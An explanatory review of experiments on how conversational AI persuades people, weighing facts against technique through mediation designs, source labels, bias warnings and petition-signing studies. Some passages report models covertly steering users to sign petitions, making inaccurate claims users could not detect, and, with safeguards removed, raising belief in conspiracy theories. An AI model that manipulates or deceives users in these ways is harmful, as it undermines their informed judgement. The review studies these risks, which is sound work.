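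Even if both assumptions hold, the design gives a range for the indirect effect and not a single number. Imai and colleagues calculated these ranges for a simulated population based on the experiment with the news story about a Latino immigrant, where the true indirect effect through anxiety was 0.301:

| Design | Range for the indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Randomize the story only | −0.175 to 0.825 |
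| Parallel | 0.090 to 0.693 |
| Parallel encouragement | 0.026 to 0.718 |

These ranges assume unlimited data, so their width comes entirely from the limits of the designs. An experiment that randomizes only the story can never establish the sign of the effect without further assumptions. The other two designs establish the sign here, but neither gives a precise estimate. Encouragement is more informative about compliers, the people whose anxiety responds to it. The true effect among compliers was 0.392, and the range was 0.089 to 0.686.

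In a crossover encouragement design, participants switch chatbots after the first conversation, and researchers encourage a randomly chosen group to return to their earlier level of trust. If trust and purchase are both yes-or-no measures, and nothing carries over from the first conversation to the second, the design gives a single estimate that applies only to people who return to their earlier trust when encouraged and not otherwise.

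Political scientists have used random encouragement in the field to study persuasion by people. Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues (2015), in *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion by members of Congress*, arranged 19 online meetings about immigration between 12 members of the House of Representatives and their constituents. They assigned background reading to 1,259 willing constituents and invited a randomly chosen group of them to a meeting. Some people didn't attend, so the researchers treated the invitation as an encouragement to attend. Attending moved opinions on a path to citizenship towards the politician's by 0.144 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised trust in the politician by 0.118 and the intention to vote for them by 13.8 percentage points.

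The invitation encouraged people to attend a meeting, so it could not show which part of the meeting persuaded them. *Logos, Ethos, Pathos* (Minozzi, Esterling and colleagues, 2012), an earlier conference paper on the same meetings, tried to find out by measuring argument, credibility and emotion. Where opinions on citizenship changed, agreement with arguments about the rule of law changed too, while trust in the politician hardly moved. The paper calls this co-movement because the experiment did not randomize the three mechanisms. The 2015 analysis, which pooled the political parties and used a different comparison group, found that trust did rise, so the two analyses point to different conclusions about whether credibility mattered.

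### One instruction changes many things

Writing a new prompt, capping the length of replies or changing the model's character directly changes only what the model does. The mediator of interest is often something about the user, such as what they know or how much they trust the assistant. In that case, even if the model follows the instruction perfectly, the instruction is only an encouragement, which can shift the mediator but not set it. A prompt can come close to setting a mediator that is a feature of the text, such as the number of claims. But the result is then about the claims sent, and the evaluator needs a quiz to find out whether users learned them.

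The bigger problem is the exclusion restriction. Suppose an instruction to be friendly raises trust by 0.5 on a seven-point scale and purchases by 2 percentage points. If trust is the only route, each point of trust raises purchases by

2 pp ÷ 0.5 = 4 pp

But the friendlier model may also explain the product more fully. If the fuller explanation accounts for 1 of the 2 pp, the true effect is 2 pp per point of trust, half the evaluator's estimate.

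A gentler instruction may make this bias worse. If it raises trust by only 0.25 points but produces the same fuller explanations, purchases rise by 0.5 percentage points through trust and 1 through the explanations, or 1.5 in total. The estimate is then 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6 percentage points per point of trust, three times the true effect. Imai and colleagues recommend subtle encouragement because it is less likely to affect the outcome in other ways, but this helps only if the side effects shrink along with the intended effect.

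Many features of a chatbot's replies change together. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a comparison of GPT-4 with human persuaders. The model wrote four times as many sentences as the humans, made more arguments and used more long words. It also agreed with people more often, exchanged more pleasantries and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. Any of these differences could explain why it was more persuasive.

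A single prompt can also change all three pathways at once. For an experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs, researchers instructed a model to sound human by giving less detail, adding spelling mistakes, leaving out praise and rhetorical questions, and going straight to its counterarguments. The full instruction is in the supplement to *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*. If only one group had received these replies, the comparison would have mixed all three pathways. The researchers used the instruction in both groups they wanted to compare, so it could not by itself create a difference between them.

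A cap on reply length also affects more than one pathway. It removes facts, leaves less room for argument and small talk, and may lead users to ask more questions. Steering a model's warmth can change the content of its replies as well as their tone.

A model given the same prompt can still send users different messages, because it responds to what they write. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which a model defended its answer more strongly the more they challenged it. Anything that makes users more argumentative can therefore change the arguments they receive.

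Evaluators can reduce these problems by using pre-written messages, as the flood-budget experiment did, but then users no longer have a conversation with the model. They can also vary two features separately, so that some users get a warm model with few facts and others a plain model with many. At a minimum, they should check whether features meant to stay fixed, such as length and the number of claims, differ between groups. These checks can reveal side effects only in the features that were measured.

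### Claims per conversation and the average for each arm

Researchers often count the claims in each conversation and ask whether people who received more of them changed their minds more. This comparison isn't randomized, even if the prompt was randomly assigned. Interested users talk for longer and draw out more claims, and they may also be easier to persuade. Measuring a mediator this way, here the number of claims, "breaks" the experimental design, as Acharya, Blackwell and Sen put it in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (2018).

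Suppose that claims have no effect at all. Half the users are curious; they receive 20 claims and shift their opinion by 12 points. The other half soon lose interest, receive 5 claims and shift by 3 points. Comparing users gives an apparent effect of

(12 − 3) ÷ (20 − 5) = 0.6 points per claim

Now suppose the experiment has another randomly assigned group, or arm, whose prompt doubles the number of claims. Curious users there receive 40 claims and the others 10, but they still shift by 12 and 3 points. The average number of claims rises from 12.5 to 25 between the arms, while the average shift is 7.5 points in both. Comparing the average shifts gives the correct effect, zero, because randomization put the same mix of curious and incurious users in each arm. The averages have to include everyone assigned to each arm, since dropping people who left early could change the mix.

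With many arms, the evaluator can regress the average shift on the average number of claims:

average shift = a + b × average claims + error

Suppose three arms deliver 5, 10 and 25 claims and shift opinion by 7, 8.5 and 13 percentage points. Going from 5 to 10 claims adds 1.5 points, and going from 10 to 25 adds 4.5, so the slope b is 0.3 points per claim in both cases. The constant a is 5.5 points.

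The three arms lie exactly on a line, but the slope may still not be the effect of a claim. A model that makes more claims may also seem more confident. If each added claim brings 0.1 pp worth of apparent confidence, the true effect of the information is 0.2 pp per claim, and the regression still gives 0.3:

0.2 (information) + 0.1 (confidence) = 0.3 pp per claim

Recruiting more people would not help, because the extra confidence is in the prompts. More arms help only if confidence and claims no longer rise together. For example, the evaluator could add an arm that makes 10 claims as confidently as the arm with 25. If confidence has no effect, this arm should shift opinion by 8.5 points, like the other arm with 10 claims. If confidence contributes 0.1 pp per claim, the shift should be

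5.5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 10 pp

The regression therefore needs only a weaker version of the exclusion restriction. Prompts may affect opinions in other ways, as long as those effects are unrelated to the number of claims. Unrelated effects scatter the arms around the line and tend to cancel out when there are many arms. Effects that grow with the number of claims change the slope, and a close fit does not rule them out.

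The method also needs large samples. *Just the facts*, an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, divided 1,297 people among eight arms that varied features of the conversation, or about 160 per arm if the groups were equal. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average shift in an arm of 160 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. An evaluator would need about 2,800 people in each of the arms with 5 and 10 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.5-point difference between them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had a large enough sample to relate information density to persuasion.

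### The same chatbot with a different label

An evaluator can leave the prompt unchanged and give users information that changes what they believe about the chatbot. The model doesn't receive this information, so its replies should change only if users write to it differently. These experiments nearly hold facts and technique fixed while changing how people regard the source.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They were told that they were talking either to an AI or to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, many described an AI's position as fixed in advance, which suggests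 that they saw little point in trying to change it.

An experiment on health found the opposite effect on persuasion. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, studied 554 people in the United States and Britain who held a conspiracy belief about COVID-19. Some discussed it with Claude Sonnet 4, knowing it was an AI. Others discussed it with the same model but believed it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted with the model about the fire service. Compared with the control group, confidence in the conspiracy fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 with the human label.

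Part of this difference may come from whom the researchers excluded. They dropped 87 people who were told their partner was human but doubted it. The 182 who remained in that group had lost 12.9 points of confidence on average, compared with 7.1 in the AI group, where the researchers had no reason to exclude similar people. If the excluded people had changed only as much as the AI group, including them would reduce the 5.9-point difference between the groups to about 4.0. If they had not changed at all, it would be about 1.7. The excluded and included people had similar initial beliefs, but this doesn't show that they were equally easy to persuade.

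Ballot and colleagues also asked why the human label worked better. People rated the supposed human as more neutral, and a mediation analysis attributed 3.9 points of the difference to this perceived neutrality. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, so changing their minds could have made their conversation partner seem more neutral.

In a third experiment, neither the label nor the model's tone had a significant effect. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told 955 people that they were talking to either an AI or an "expert", and separately varied whether the model's tone was neutral or human-like. In the expert group, 21% suspected an AI, while 45% clearly wrote as if they had talked to a human. Excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert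 group than the AI group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

The three experiments may be compatible, because the effect of an AI label depends on which human the AI is compared with. Tomaino compared the AI with an ordinary participant, Boissin and colleagues with an expert, and Ballot and colleagues with people training for or working in particular professions. The topics also differed widely. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more wary of AI when their health is at stake, and that attitudes to AI may have worsened since the earlier study. No experiment has varied these factors together, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that disclosing that a chatbot is an AI will make it either more or less persuasive.

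Researchers can also change how people see the source by warning them about it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to correct the view. Before the conversation, each saw either a blank screen, a note about bias in no particular direction, or one of two warnings that the model was biased against their political party. The stronger warning included a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side.

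On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points after a blank screen and by 0.86 points after the stronger warning. The stronger warning cut the change by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 40%, and the milder warning cut it by 23%. If some of the 1.20-point fall came only from asking people the same question twice, the stronger warning removed more than 28% of the model's persuasive effect.

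The stronger warning may have reduced persuasion by lowering trust, but it also changed the conversations. People who saw it wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed the model. Because GPT-4.1 replied to what they wrote, the warning may have changed the facts and arguments they received. The 28% is therefore the warning's total effect on persuasion, through trust and every other route.

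A newer experiment makes trust an even less certain explanation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that a model can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two studies with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48%, while general trust in generative AI fell by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points out of 100. In one study, also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. The general warning may have made people check the facts more skeptically, resist the arguments, or lose trust in this particular chatbot but not in AI as a whole.

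In Tomaino's studies and in the bias-warning experiment, the group that argued more was less persuaded. Arguing may help people resist persuasion, or people may argue because they remain unconvinced. To find out, an evaluator could randomly assign some users to challenge the assistant and others only to listen. If the assistant answered freely, the challengers would probably hear more evidence, which might persuade them. Giving both groups the same pre-written replies would prevent this, but challengers might then notice that the assistant was not responding to their challenges.

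## How much of AI persuasion comes from facts and how much from technique?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared many experimental conditions, using 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 0–100 scale, talked for about nine minutes to a model that argued for it, and then rated the position again. Comparing them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation removes any change caused by answering the same question twice.

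### Eight ways to argue

For each conversation, the researchers picked one of eight prompts at random. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In the information prompt, they asked for lots of facts and evidence. In four others, they asked the model to tell stories, to show that other people agree, to appeal to the user's own moral values (moral reframing) or to draw out the user's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The last two combined several techniques.

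Conversations with the basic prompt shifted opinions by about 8.3 percentage points, and those with the information prompt by about 10.6. Averaged across the studies, the difference was 2.29 points (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. The basic prompt gave no instructions about facts or technique, leaving the model free to use both, and it achieved nearly four-fifths of the information prompt's effect.

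Personalization added even less. The researchers tried giving the model the user's initial opinion and reasons, fine-tuning it on conversations that included personal details, and using such details to select its replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

To test whether facts explained the information prompt's success, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in the conversations, and it found 466,769. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers then compared the average number of claims under each prompt with the average opinion afterwards. The two averages correlated at 0.76 (interval 0.05 to 0.99), and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

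The slope measures how steeply persuasion rises with the number of claims, and the correlation measures how closely the prompts follow that line. The interval for the correlation is so wide that the prompts might follow the line almost perfectly or hardly at all. With only eight prompts, a single one can strongly influence the fit, and the information prompt had both the most claims and the largest effect. As in any comparison across arms, the slope may also partly reflect a more confident tone.

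One result from the same study suggests that something besides the number of claims matters. The researchers trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply will change the user's mind most. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source chatbots, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. The researchers take the joint rise as further evidence for the role of information. But at 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims account for

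1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

or 15% of the gain. The first few claims in a conversation may be worth more than later ones, which would raise this share. Even so, much of the gain probably came from the reward model picking more relevant facts or better arguments, and the count can't distinguish between these.

The slope fits the most persuasive conversations better. The researchers used machine learning to find the 500 conversations they expected to have the strongest effect. These averaged 22.1 claims and shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4 points in the average condition. The slope predicts about 5 of the 6.5 extra points from the 16.5 extra claims.

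### What "explains 44%" means

The same researchers used a two-stage regression to estimate that information density explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects across all their conditions.

In the first stage, a machine-learning method called a random forest predicts the average number of claims in each condition. It uses only what the researchers controlled: the study, the language model, its training, the prompt and the use of personal information. The prediction for a participant therefore stays the same even if their curiosity draws out more claims. In the second stage, a linear regression predicts each participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, the study and the predicted number of claims.

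The researchers then compare this regression with two others using R², the share of the variation in final opinions that a regression accounts for. One leaves out the predicted claims. The other adds the best available prediction of how persuasive each condition was, which sets an upper limit on what any feature of the conditions could explain. With invented values:

| Regression | R² |
|---|---|
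| Initial opinion and study | 0.6000 |
| The same, plus predicted claims | 0.6044 |
| The same, plus the best prediction for each condition | 0.6100 |

(0.6044 − 0.6000) ÷ (0.6100 − 0.6000) = 44%

In this example, the predicted number of claims accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in people's opinions, but for 44% of the variation that depends on the combination of model, training and prompt. That share was 75% among models that had only their developers' own training, or further training on top of it. The number of claims is therefore a fairly good predictor of which combinations are more persuasive.

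The 44% is the share of the variation in persuasion that information density explains, not the share of persuasion that came from facts. If every model had made exactly ten claims, information density would have explained none of the variation, even if all the persuasion had come from facts. Using the slope instead, the average condition's 5.6 claims, at 0.30 points each, account for 1.7 of its 9.4 points, or 18%. But this assumes that the same slope holds down to zero claims, where the relationship may be much steeper. The regression also attributes to claims the effects of anything else that rises and falls with them, so it doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion.

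### Slowing the model to human speed

A more direct test is to take claims away from a persuasive model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in a series of contests between AI and people. In the first three studies, participants in the UK discussed one of ten policies by text with an AI or a human, without being told which. The AI models all had the information prompt. The human persuaders were random online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament among such workers, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI's lead ranged from 4.6 points over the debaters to 8.2 over the random workers.

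The AI's replies were also longer and faster, averaging 294 words and arriving in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second study, the researchers therefore limited some of the AI models to the debaters' typical length and speed. They also brought back 43 of the debaters after two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

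Controlling reply length took some care, because some models overshot the limit in their prompt and others undershot it. The researchers reset each model's target every day:

target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If E is 54 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its new target is (54 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 50 words. Hitting this target makes the model's overall average match the debaters', though individual messages can still be longer or shorter.

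The AI's lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 points without the limits and 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6) with them. The limits also cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

The limits also changed how participants rated the conversation on 0–100 scales. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the limits acted mainly on information. The ratings support this conclusion, although people gave them after the conversation, so they may partly reflect its outcome. The drops in feeling understood and enjoyment were more than half as large as those in argument strength and learning, which suggests that the limits affected more than information.

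The experiment does not isolate the effect of information, because it changed length and delay together and both can also affect persuasion in other ways. A 50-word reply has room for fewer facts, but also for fewer examples, rebuttals and acknowledgements of what the user said. A 90-second wait gives the user time to think of objections, however many facts the reply contains. To separate these effects, an evaluator would need an arm with long, slow replies, one with short, immediate replies, and one with long, quick replies that contain only 12 claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the number of claims and the number of words in one regression, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This favors information over length as the explanation, but they did not randomize the two separately.

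The number of claims alone does not seem to explain how persuasive the debaters were. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to an implied total of roughly 4.6. The limited AI made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have made up for making fewer claims with better technique, or the delay and short replies may have hurt the AI in other ways. A regression on all the conversations also estimated humans to be 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, although the interval of −0.1 to 3.0 just includes zero.

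Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two studies, the number of claims still predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89) on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of claims adds the same amount of persuasion. The AI without limits made 25 more claims than the AI with limits and persuaded people by 4.2 points more, or 0.17 points per extra claim. This is little more than half the slope in the earlier study, as expected if each further claim adds less than the one before.

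It is still unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't distinguish. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular user, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two explanations, the user responds to the content of the claims, so the effect belongs to the information pathway. The third is closer to technique, because the user responds to the number of arguments and might be just as impressed by different facts. An evaluator could test the third explanation by adding true but irrelevant claims, which should persuade users only if they treat quantity as a sign of a strong case.

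Most of the effect did not last. When 2,782 participants rated their opinions again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the earlier study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

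The effect may have decayed because people forgot the facts, heard the other side or were never deeply convinced, but nobody tested what they remembered. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster. The AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its initial size as the human persuaders' did, and it should have faded faster than theirs if the AI had merely overwhelmed people with text.

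### When asking for facts backfires

The information prompt does not help every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants on raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 and on in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. They compared a plain instruction to persuade with an information prompt, which in the first experiment was word for word the one from the UK study. Their main outcome was whether a participant supported the chatbot's side at all, so the effects are changes in the percentage of people who did:

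| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

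Averaged over all models, the information prompt gave no advantage in either experiment. The evidence for GPT's losses is stronger than the evidence for Claude's and Grok's gains. In the first experiment, a difference of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance, and only GPT-4.1's drop was larger. The second experiment's estimates are less precise, but a newer GPT model showed a loss twice as large.

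In the UK study, by contrast, GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were more persuasive with the information prompt than with any other. The newer models may respond to this prompt differently, and participants may have less to learn about two familiar American issues than about 707 British ones. No experiment has tested these explanations.

To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to draw up a list of ten persuasion strategies from samples of the conversations, then used GPT-5.2 to rate how prominent each strategy was in 4,790 conversations. More explicit evidence was not associated with more opinion change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the user phone a state representative, were associated with much more opinion change, and GPT-5 made them unusually often under the plain prompt. Rebutting the user was associated with less change.

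These associations may arise because the chatbot responds to how persuaded the user is. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded, and more likely to rebut someone who isn't, so both patterns would appear even if neither strategy had any effect. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the associations as causal. They also rated how prominent evidence was instead of counting claims, so we can't tell whether the information prompt failed because GPT sent too few additional facts or because those facts didn't persuade anyone. Either way, the effect of telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably indicate how persuasive the facts are.

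### The same argument in a different form

Another way to separate facts from technique is to keep the argument fixed and vary its delivery. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with GPT-4 in two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on school education. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read a message tailored to their background and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly. A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counseling method that helps people find their own reasons to change.

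To check that only the form differed, the researchers had GPT-4o summarize the core argument of each conversation or message in one sentence, then compared the summaries by computer. The summaries overlapped heavily across the four groups. All but one treatment shifted opinions significantly, usually by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor interaction clearly outperformed the generic message.

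The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would have missed a gain from personalization as small as the 0.43 points in the UK study. The two studies therefore agree that personalization adds little, but their results differ on interaction. In the UK study, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 with GPT-4.5. The number of facts might explain this, since a seven-turn conversation has room for many more than a short message. A one-sentence summary can confirm that two texts make the same argument, but not that they support it with the same number of facts.

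Of the treatments covered here, the motivational interviews come closest to technique without information. Argyle and colleagues report that the model offered no new information or arguments in these interviews and worked only with what participants brought up. This was often the weakest treatment, and it had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. It did shift opinions on education, so people can change their minds somewhat without receiving new facts from the model.

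### Taking the facts away

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for candidates before elections, first in the United States and later in Canada and Poland. They initially rated 27 strategies in the American conversations and found that polite, factual and personalized replies were associated with more persuasion. They tested strategies in an experiment only after reviewers objected to relying on these observations.

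In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee wrote that observing that the AI used a strategy "is correlational" and asked for an experiment that randomized the strategies. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who signed their review, added that it was hardly surprising that the models were respectful and fact-based, because the prompts had told them to be.

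The researchers responded with new experiments. In Canada and Poland, they told some models to persuade without facts or evidence. These models mostly told stories instead and were significantly less persuasive. In Poland, the researchers also sharply reduced personalization in some conversations. This made no significant difference, even though responding to what the user said had been strongly associated with persuasion in the United States, so the referee's objection was fair. Facts, personalization and politeness had all looked effective in the American data. The researchers did not vary politeness, and of the other two, only the use of facts made a significant difference.

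One weakness of the no-facts experiment is that its prompt also banned rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking, which another referee called "extremely lobotomizing". The referee asked for examples of what a model wrote under such a prompt. The supplement to the final paper includes some, and the referee accepted the next revision. Chen and colleagues later raised a similar concern, that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at persuasion in general. Because the prompt removed reasoning as well as facts, the drop in persuasion is the most that the facts alone could have contributed, unless the stories made up for some of the loss.

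The size of the loss also varied. In the supplement, Lin and colleagues report how people said they would vote if the election were held that day. Talking to an AI that supported the Canadian Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share by 7.2 points when the AI could use facts and by 2.5 points when it could not. For his opponent, Mark Carney, and for both candidates in Poland, banning facts made no significant difference to this measure. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and people who expect persuasion may discount stories more than evidence.

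Facts have the strongest evidence of the elements of AI persuasion that researchers have deliberately varied. In Britain, they persuaded people more than storytelling, moral appeals or careful listening did, and removing them weakened persuasion in two other countries. But no experiment has yet changed the number of facts while keeping the reasoning, length and tone the same, so we don't know how much of the effect comes from facts and how much from technique.

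### Claims can persuade without being true

In the UK study, a search-enabled model rated 81% of claims as accurate. The information prompt lowered this share for some of the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62% under this prompt and 78% under the others. Inaccurate claims did not seem to drive the persuasion, since among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive.

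Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

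Results are mixed on whether a persuader gains by inventing evidence, as we might expect if users can't recognize false claims. In the UK study, telling the model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction barely changed the share of inaccurate claims. Costello and colleagues used a much stronger manipulation, a truth constraint, which removed about a third of the effect even when the model did argue for the conspiracy theory. When the model argued against the theory, the constraint made no significant difference, but few of its claims had been false without it.

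Inventing facts probably helps a persuader most when little true evidence supports their case. Fact-checking rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, whereas someone arguing about taxes or housing can usually find true facts for either side. The instruction to be accurate may also have made the model's tone more cautious, so the missing falsehoods may not account for all of the lost persuasion.

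Without the constraint, truth gave no advantage on average. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants said they learned more from the conversations that promoted the theory. However, more participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory (16%) than when it argued for it (7%).

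More false claims did not mean more persuasion either. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims for them were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points, though 89% of its claims were false. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that accuracy made Claude more persuasive. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

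In the first experiment, participants heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, then learned that it had misled them and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This fits the information pathway, because if the false claims had produced the belief, rebutting them should remove it. But that would only have returned belief to its starting level. The further drop must have come from the persuasive new arguments in the second conversation, from learning that the AI had been deceptive, or from both.

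## Does the pathway that changes opinions also change actions?

Most of the evidence that facts drive AI persuasion comes from experiments that measured opinions, whereas the savings example ends in a purchase. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. One of the best strategies for changing opinions produced the fewest petition signatures.

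### Getting people to sign

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, asylum seekers' right to work and the welfare of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition, then chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone could then sign on a separate page by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

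In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. It also raised donations to the organization by 4.9% of a small study bonus. People clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that raised money for the organization, but this effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

The second experiment, with 9,950 people, compared eight strategies. Two gave people information, either about the issue or about what an individual's action achieves. Five others each used a different technique: stirring up empathy and outrage, helping people plan when and how to act, describing them as someone who acts on their values, leading them through growing commitments, or asking them to imagine regretting inaction. The eighth let the model combine the other seven. None targeted the emotional pathway as defined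 here, because the outrage was about the cause, not the user's relationship with the model.

Signing rose by 19.7 points on average. The combined strategy raised it most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and growing commitments (20.6). Information about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points.

### How strong is the evidence for separate mechanisms?

The researchers conclude that information drives the effect on opinions but not the effect on actions. Part of their case rests on correlations across experimental conditions, which were combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and strategies in the second. The table adds approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the number of conditions:

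| Correlation between | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
| Self-reported learning and effect on opinion | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Self-reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.61 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

The first row is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because the intervals also include fairly strong positive correlations. In the first experiment, each condition had only about 430 people, so chance alone could shift its effect on signing by up to 5 points either way, which is enough to hide a real relationship.

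Noise was less of a problem in the second experiment, which had about 1,000 people per strategy. The researchers' test for differences between the strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, where chance alone would give about 7. Roughly

1 − 7 ÷ 22.4 = 69%

of the variation in the signing effects was therefore real. Noise at this level would shrink a true correlation to about √0.69 = 0.83 of its size. The bigger difficulty is that there were only eight strategies, with signing effects that all fell within 7.5 points of each other. After correcting for the noise, even a true correlation of about 0.95 would be compatible with the data.

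The correlations with learning are more informative, at least in the first experiment, where the intervals for opinion and signing don't overlap. But learning and opinion are both self-reported. People who have just changed their minds may say they learned a lot, which would raise the correlation with opinion without changing the correlation with signing.

Comparing the prompts directly gives better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first experiment, the issue-information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for a varied set of other persuasion prompts, but the two had similar effects on signing, at 12 and 13 points. In the second, where the researchers had planned this comparison in advance, issue information raised signing by about 4 points less than the average of the other seven strategies (with a margin of error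 of roughly 3 points). Telling a model to supply facts about the issue therefore does seem to get fewer signatures than the alternatives.

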